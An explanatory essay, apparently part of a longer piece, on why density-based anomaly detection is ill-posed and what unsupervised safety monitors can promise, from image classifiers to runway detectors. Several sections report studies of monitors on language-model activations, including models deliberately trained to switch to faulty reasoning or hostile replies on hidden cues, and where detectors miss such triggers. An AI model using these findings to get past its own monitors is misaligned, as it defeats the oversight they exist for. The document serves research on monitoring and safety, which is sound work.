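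Suppose half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, and all breeds of a species are equally common. Each dog breed then has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. If the detector is meant to find other animals, but the model wrongly gives parrots a probability of 0.1%, it rates parrots as twice as probable as any dog breed. If the breeds differ in frequency, a detector that flags the least probable pictures starts with the rarest dogs.

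To fix this, Li and colleagues propose coarse-graining, which replaces x with a less detailed description h(x) that keeps the attributes needed to recognize anomalies and ideally nothing else. Here h(x) would be the species. Dogs and cats then each have a probability of about 50%, and parrots stand out because theirs is still 0.1%.

A kennel club looking for rare breeds would need the fine detail that this coarse-graining discards. Li and colleagues accept that the user decides what counts as out-of-distribution, but they add that the right coarse-graining may be hard to specify accurately even when the user has a definition. "Anything other than a cat or a dog" is a clear enough instruction to a person, but h has to be a function of pixels, and somebody has to decide how it should treat a wolf, a toy dog or a drawing of a cat.

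They make the same point about typicality. The centre of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions looks extremely atypical when judged by its length. But one could just as well check the average of the 3,072 coordinates, which stays close to zero for ordinary draws, with a standard deviation of 0.018. By that test the centre looks perfectly typical, while the vector of all ones, whose length is exactly typical, is 55 standard deviations out. The tests disagree about the same distribution because each measures a different feature of the data.

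### The right feature on the wrong scale

Le Lan and Dinh warn that density scoring can go wrong even if someone solves this problem and finds a description that contains only what matters. Even when each coordinate stands for one meaningful property, stretching them separately can change how points rank by density.

Americans, for example, measure fuel economy in miles per gallon, and Europeans measure it in litres per 100 kilometres. Both scales measure exactly the property of interest, and one figure is 235 divided by the other. Suppose that in miles per gallon, the density of cars at 50 is a quarter of the density at 20. Converting to litres per 100 kilometres multiplies each density by the square of the miles per gallon, apart from a constant, and that square is 6.25 times as large at 50 as at 20. On the European scale, the density of the more economical cars is therefore about 1.6 times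 that of the less economical ones.

So density scoring requires the user to name the features and also to choose a scale, which amounts to choosing a background distribution for those features. With a single feature, the user can avoid choosing a scale by naming a direction, as in "flag the cars that burn the most fuel". But naming a direction already specifies which anomalies matter, and it makes the density unnecessary.

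### Categories that someone had to draw

Coarse-graining from pixels to species gives probabilities that don't depend on coordinates. But someone still has to choose the categories, as with the bank's categories of payments, and what counts as an anomaly depends on that choice.

Le Lan and Dinh give examples from language processing, where someone must decide how to split text into units and whether to count different forms of a word as one. Suppose a detector looks for unusual words in maintenance reports, where "corrode", "corrodes", "corroded" and "corroding" occur 3 times each and "gasket" occurs 8 times. Each form of "corrode" is rarer than "gasket" if the detector counts the forms separately, but if it merges them, "corrode" occurs 12 times and "gasket" is rarer.

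Dividing a class into k equally common subtypes divides the probability of each by k, just as stretching a region of continuous data to k times its size divides its density by k. The factor of 100 between dogs and cats arises because one has 1,000 categories and the other has 10, and those numbers may reflect breeders' habits more than the animals themselves.

Merging categories differs from applying an invertible map because merging loses information. This difference doesn't help in choosing the categories, since someone must still decide what information to lose. A theorem from the philosophy of classification describes what happens if we try to avoid that decision by considering all possible categories and giving them equal weight.

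### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem in the 1960s. He named it after Andersen's story because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. An example with three birds shows why.

| Bird | White? | Large? | Do the first two answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
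| C | No | No | Yes |

Going by the first two features, A and C are furthest apart because they differ in both, while B differs from each of them in only one. Describing the birds by the first and third features instead loses no information, since anyone who knows whether a bird is white and whether the answers agree can work out whether it is large. But now B and C are furthest apart, with A in between. If all three features count equally, every pair of birds differs in exactly two, so none is the odd one out.

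The general theorem covers every feature built from a given vocabulary with "and", "or" and "not". If the vocabulary distinguishes n kinds of things, each feature corresponds to a set of those kinds, so there are 2ⁿ features. Two different kinds share the features whose sets contain both. Each of the other n − 2 kinds may or may not be in such a set, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² features. Another 2ⁿ⁻² features apply only to the first kind, and 2ⁿ⁻² only to the second. With four kinds, for example, there are 16 features, and each pair shares 4. If similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number that apply to at least one of the two kinds, it is exactly one third for every pair.

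A detector that scored things by how little they resemble the others would therefore give everything the same score, much as density scoring does after the percentile map. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped the theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who classified by "grue" would consider a blue emerald first examined after that date normal and a green one anomalous.

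Counting only "real" features, to rule out ones like "the answers agree" and "grue", is a poor way to rescue similarity. Blumson tests several versions of this restriction in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022). Counting only features that something actually has leaves every resemblance at one third. Counting only the most specific features, those that pick out a single kind, makes every resemblance zero, because no two kinds share one. An influential proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong allows features joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that it too leaves each thing with at most one feature, and so makes every resemblance zero. He would instead keep all features and weight them by how natural or important they are.

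*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes one way to set the weights, giving a feature more weight if a shorter computer program can generate the set of things that have it. "Grue" presumably needs a longer program than "green", since its definition includes a date. But program length depends on the programming language, and in a language with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" built in, the definition of "green" needs the date instead. Switching languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for very long programs but can change which of two short programs is shorter.

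The theorem rules out deriving a measure of similarity from logic and counting alone. A detector's results therefore depend on weights, and if its builder did not choose any, they came from the data format or the network. The theorem doesn't show that all weights are equally good, since Blumson's naturalness might be an objective matter that science could discover.

### Can learned features supply the weights?

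Many practitioners would accept that the problem is ill-posed in theory but consider it well posed enough in practice. They would argue that nobody counts "grue" as a colour, and that an encoder trained on millions of photographs has already learned which differences people care about. With features from such an encoder, density scoring separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC above 0.9, whereas on pixels it did far worse than guessing. Larger encoders tend to do even better.

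In the simplest of several tests, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance on these features separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to represent the difference between cats and dogs, even though most people would notice it.

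A network with more to learn should have richer features, so Li and colleagues also examined encoders trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. One set of anomalies was ImageNet-OOD, photographs from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of those categories. To see how much of the remaining error came from the features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and anomalies, an advantage no real detector has. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large encoder trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Still, the features improved only slowly as the encoders grew.

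Ordinary detectors fell well short of that classifier because, although the features contained the necessary information, knowing which of it to use required examples of the anomalies. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in feature space that best separated normal images from a particular set of anomalies, and computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. On ImageNet-OOD, this raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four encoders. But the directions that helped with one set of anomalies hurt with others. For one encoder, those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector considerably worse at finding pictures of textures and of wild plants and animals.

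Even with good features, it was still unclear how to scale them. Li and colleagues modelled each ImageNet category as a Gaussian on ResNet-50 features, with a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally variable. As they did so, the model fitted normal images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. Ding and colleagues had found the opposite with DINOv2 features, where better-fitting models were also better detectors. Whether a more accurate density helps therefore depends on the encoder, as one would expect if each encoder implies its own background distribution.

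Scale does improve detection. Li and colleagues measured how many anomalies a detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images, using the classifier's highest output as the score. The table compares the smallest and largest encoders in that test.

| Encoder | ImageNet-OOD images accepted | Texture images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 57% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 45% | 34% |

Part of such gains may come from encoders that were already trained on the anomalies. In a comparison of 54 networks, those first trained on the larger ImageNet, from which the ImageNet-OOD anomalies were drawn, detected these anomalies much better, even though their accuracy on normal images hardly changed. This is a good way to build a detector, and it works because the network learns from its training data which other categories exist.

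Giving a network explicit examples of anomalies also works, within limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

The practitioners' view therefore holds when the anomalies of interest differ from normal data in ways the encoder was trained to represent. That covers a good deal of ordinary use and most benchmarks, but not cases where two users of the same encoder want different things. Suppose a hospital trains a detector on chest scans from one machine, then buys a second machine whose images have a slightly different texture. An engineer who needs to know when the diagnostic software is being used outside the conditions it was tested in wants the detector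 to flag every scan from the new machine. A radiologist looking for unfamiliar diseases wants it to flag only the scans of patients who have one. Both users have the same normal data and the same features, so these can't determine which scans the detector should flag.

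## What can an unsupervised safety monitor promise?

The hospital's detector is an unsupervised safety monitor, which means it learns what normal operation looks like without labelled examples of harm and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Some monitors check sensor inputs, such as an aircraft's camera images. Others check the requests people send to a chatbot, or the chatbot's activations, which are the numbers its neural network computes internally. With enough normal data, a designer can control a monitor's false alarm rate on similar data, but can't tell from that data how much harm the monitor will catch.

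### One harmful event among ten thousand alarms

Suppose a system handles one million events a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor flags the 1% with the lowest density. That makes 10,000 alarms. If harmful events have the same spread of scores as normal ones, the monitor flags about 1% of the harmful events, or one. A random sample of 10,000 events would contain as many on average. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing all the alarms to find that one event takes 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working full time.

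The same monitor, with the same number of alarms, could also do much better or slightly worse:

| Share of harmful events in the lowest-density 1% | Harmful events caught per day | Alarms per harmful event caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The normal data are the same in every row, so a more accurate density model would not show which row applies. The monitor flags 100 times as many events as there are harmful ones, so even in the best case, 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

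A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch harmful events either. If every harmful event scored exactly at the 90th percentile of normal scores, the AUROC would be 0.90, but a monitor that flags only the top 1% would catch none of them.

### Rare inputs, errors and harm

People often expect one monitor to find rare inputs, inputs the system gets wrong, and harmful behaviour. With a chatbot, any of these can occur without the others.

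| Event | Rare input | Error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a recipe in Faroese, which the chatbot answers well | Yes | No | No |
| A common arithmetic question, which it gets wrong | No | Yes | Usually not |
| An ordinary-looking request for a scam email, which it writes well | No | No | Yes |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that designers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, rather than by whether it detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They warned that very good results on OOD inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) takes the same view and points out that even the training data often contain inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

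A more recent experiment with aircraft shows how much the two targets can differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range. The second looks for rare inputs by measuring each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced during correct detections.

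The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data, and the network made a mistake on 20.2% of them. These percentages follow from the rates that Dario and colleagues report:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Rare inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
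| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting 19.1% of the images at random would have caught about 19% of the errors, so the rare-input monitor was barely better than chance at finding them. It may still have identified rare images correctly. The three monitors' combined gain was almost the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other, but the gains from three monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way. Only the monitor of internal values clearly beat chance, and it had learned from detections that someone had marked as correct.

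The best detector for one target may not be the best for another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on a classifier's output probabilities were best at catching its mistakes, even when other scores were best at detecting OOD images. One reason is that uncertainty about a label differs from unfamiliarity. As Li and colleagues note, a classifier can be confident about an image of something that was not in its training data.

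A monitor can also look for changes in the whole data stream instead of judging single inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a change as harmful only if it raises the system's expected loss too far above its level before deployment. The loss can measure errors or harm, but someone has to specify how bad each outcome is.

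### Anomaly detectors on language-model activations

Monitoring activations might seem to avoid the problem, because activations are closer than inputs to what the model is doing. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs produced by unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look ordinary. Researchers need models with a known anomaly to test it, so they usually train one in.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names.

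The table gives AUROCs for Llama on seven of the tasks, with scores combined across layers. The first column uses the Mahalanobis distance on the activations. The second uses a normalizing flow as a density model. The third uses the flow only to change coordinates, then measures the Mahalanobis distance on its output.

| Task | Distance on activations | Density under the flow | Distance on the flow's output |
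|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.999 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.497 | 0.965 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.553 |
| City populations | 0.491 | 0.472 | 0.475 |

On the addition task, the same flow was almost perfect at detecting anomalies or no better than guessing, depending on how Johnston and colleagues used it. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates, because the flow was trained on the original model's activations, while the distances used the mean and covariance of the trusted examples. Across all ten tasks, the flow's density averaged 0.581 and the distance on its output averaged 0.737.

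The task mattered even more. Llama had learned to use the faulty rule on the sentiment and population questions, but the detectors in the table could not detect when it was doing so. On the population questions, a detector that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours reached 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama.

Results also varied with the features and the layer. Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues used estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the neighbourhood detector scored 0.957 with these estimates and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, it scored 0.432 with the estimates and 0.658 with activations. With Llama on sentiment, the distance on the estimates scored 0.809 at layer 31 but 0.322 when combined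 across layers. Without examples of the anomaly, a designer could not have known to choose layer 31.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection easier on only one task and often made it much harder. Some of the earlier success probably came from detecting unfamiliar names, which are rare inputs, rather than faulty reasoning.

Also giving the detectors unlabelled test data raised the best average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in that data, and the gain would probably be much smaller if only one event in 10,000 were harmful.

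In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani trained Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply in response to a cue. When the cue was a fixed tag in the prompt, the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC fell to 0.554, although the model gave the hostile reply just as reliably.

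Their own method scored 1.000 and 0.982 on the same two tests. It makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss changes on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model uses the same internal processing for the new input as for the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. This comparison doesn't depend on how one writes down the activations, but the size of a "small" change still depends on how one writes down the parameters. The method also needs much more computation per input, and it needs examples known to be normal in both their processing and their output.

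### How much harm do such detectors catch?

These tests used behaviour that researchers had built in. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful content in six ordinary language models. They fitted detectors to activations from the end of each model's own response, using about 206,000 safe examples per model. The harmful examples came from three collections, covering harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

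Their method expands the activations into a long list of features, only a small share of which are active for any one text. It groups the safe examples into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and scores a new text by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The table shows the share of harmful examples that each of four detectors caught on the five larger models, with false alarms on 5% of familiar safe text. The last detector learned from labelled harmful examples.

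| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Cluster distance | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 46% | 66% | 68% | 96% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 41% | 38% | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 64% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 42% | 73% | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64% | 62% | 26% | 94% |

The cluster distance had its highest AUROC, 0.937, on LLaMA3, yet it caught only 46% of the harmful examples there. In the system with a million events a day, that would mean about 46 harmful events among 50,000 alarms. That is far more than the five that random selection would find, but reviewers would still have to check about 1,100 alarms for each harmful event.

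The unsupervised detectors also had help that a real monitor would lack. Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires harmful examples to compute. But the supervised detector had labels for the kinds of harm in the test, so the table doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind.

Unfamiliar but harmless text caused more false alarms. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the cluster distance flagged between 12% and 92% of text from two harmless sources absent from its training data, depending on the model. At Qwen3's rate of 83%, if 100,000 of a million daily events changed to text of that kind, the number of alarms would rise from 50,000 to about 128,000. The 5% false alarm rate held only for data like the familiar safe text.

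Chen and colleagues largely repaired this by labelling 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, then rescaling the scores separately in each cluster. The false alarm rate on the unfamiliar text fell to 4.1% or less. The repair worked because harmful text and unfamiliar harmless text tended to fall in different clusters, which only the labels could reveal. The repair used the same sources as the test, so it shows only that a few labels can correct for a change someone has already noticed.

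Harmful prompts can differ from safe ones in opposite directions in different models. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fits a detector to 200 safe prompts and measures the angle between each new prompt's activations and a reference direction. Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one small Qwen model and smaller angles in another. The detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.937 on all six model variants in the study because it flags both unusually large and unusually small angles. A rule that flagged only large angles would have failed on the second Qwen model.

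### What aviation guidance asks designers to state

Safety engineers in aviation and road vehicles start from a written description of the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning. Dario and colleagues report that EASA's definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions.

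For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues specified a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight, among other conditions. A check against such limits gives the same result in nautical miles, kilometres or the logarithm of either, because it compares a reading with a boundary and does not use density. The result also doesn't depend on how common the condition was in the training data. This mattered because 36% of the original training images lay outside the permitted range of positions and attitudes, and a density model trained on all the images would have treated those positions as normal.

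Such limits work only for quantities that someone can name and measure. The runway data did not include the weather, so the monitor could not check for fog, even though the specification excluded fog.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance also distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its "situation representation", which is its internal picture of the scene. The paper argues that established methods exist for monitoring inputs and outputs but not for monitoring this representation. It proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content that earlier tests showed such predictions depend on. An ordinary-looking image can fail this check. Here too, the designers have to specify which features matter before the monitor can check for them.

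### What a monitor's specification should contain

A specification for any unsupervised monitor could follow the same approach and make its assumptions explicit. For a chatbot, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Harmful answers, whether or not the request is rare |
| Anomalies of concern | Help with fraud, help with weapons, and a test set for each |
| Normal data | Three months of reviewed conversations, in English and Spanish |
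| Representation | Activations at layer 20, at the end of the answer, with each value divided by its standard deviation |
| Background | Uniform in those coordinates, or a named sample of other conversations |
| False alarms | At most 1% of harmless conversations, measured separately for each language and for new kinds of text |
| Response | A person reviews the conversation within an hour |

The background is the entry designers are most likely to leave out, because density scoring supplies one by default. Writing it down lets others question whether harmful answers are likely to be distributed that way.

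The representation is hard to choose without examples of anomalies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer some help with the related choice of a score. They measure how tightly an image classifier's features cluster by category and use the measurements to predict a shortlist of scores that should work well. On networks with a new architecture, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score overall was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap left by always using the strongest single score. But someone still has to choose from the shortlist, and the predictor learned from benchmark anomalies on other networks.

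The designer should also specify how to measure each rate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends setting thresholds on separate clean data, then measuring false alarms, misses and how much time an alarm leaves to act. For each listed anomaly, the size of the test set limits what the designer can claim. If a monitor catches 50 of 100 test examples, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If it catches all of 300, the designer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of anomalies of that kind. The designer cannot give such a figure for unlisted anomalies, and an average over benchmarks is not a substitute.

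A monitor should also beat simpler alternatives at the same false alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made this comparison for supervised monitors on 15 language models. On reworded requests, a classifier that counted only words and word pairs ranked harmful requests better than an established activation monitor on every model. Monitors using activations from just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' refusals caught 32% at the same false alarm rate. However, that gain tracked each model's decision to refuse, and a monitor that mostly tracks this decision cannot catch a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer.

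### Testing sensitivity to coordinates

No monitor can pass a test against every change of coordinates, but designers can find out how much their results depend on choices they made without a reason. One way to do it is as follows:

1. List the alternatives that the team would have accepted just as readily, such as logarithms instead of raw values, or features rescaled to length 1.
2. Fit the monitor again in each version, and set each threshold to the same false alarm rate on held-out normal data.
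3. Count how many alarms the versions share. Two unrelated monitors that each flag 1% of events would share about 1% of their alarms.
4. Repeat the fit in the original coordinates with a different random seed, to see how much disagreement comes from training alone.
5. Compare the catch rates for each listed anomaly.

If two versions shared only 20% of their alarms, as in the collider study, 8,000 of the 10,000 daily alarms would depend on which version the team chose. This would not matter much if both versions caught the same harmful events, which is why the last step is necessary. If the monitor is a density model and the map is invertible, the team can convert the original density with the change-of-variables formula instead of fitting a second model.

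The alternatives have to include nonlinear ones, because a monitor based on the exact Mahalanobis distance would automatically pass a linear test. In practice, programmers often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, as in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026). The effect of that constant depends on the units, so the monitor's scores may change slightly.

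### Why keep monitors that learn only from normal data?

A supervised monitor has the opposite weakness because it depends on a list of known harms. Chen and colleagues argue that such lists are rarely complete, because new kinds of harm keep appearing, and that avoiding this dependence can justify losing some accuracy on known harms. They do not recommend replacing supervised monitors with unsupervised ones, and they warn that an operator who tires of false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real harm.

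Looking for rare inputs worked well in one case in the runway test. When Dario and colleagues brightened the images to a medium degree, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 45%. The rare-input monitor caught 99% of the errors, while the monitor of internal values caught 28%. The rare-input monitor did so by rejecting 98% of all the images, which would be useless under normal conditions but is a sensible response to a faulty camera. Neither monitor was trained on brightened images.

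However, brightness was one of the four properties that the rare-input monitor measured, so its designers had partly anticipated the fault. When the images were given a medium-strength blur that imitates frosted glass, the error rate rose to 39%, and the monitor caught only 16% of those errors while rejecting 19% of the images. An unsupervised monitor can catch a failure that nobody listed if the failure affects something it measures.

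This is a good reason to give such a monitor part of the reviewers' time. A company that can check 10,000 events a day might take 8,000 from a supervised monitor, 1,000 from a density monitor and 1,000 at random. Reviewers would skip only the least suspicious fifth of the supervised monitor's alarms that they would otherwise have checked. The density monitor may turn up a new kind of harm, which reviewers can label and add to the supervised monitor's training data. The random checks will find only about one harmful event every ten days, but over time they let the company estimate how much harm the two monitors miss, without assuming what that harm looks like.
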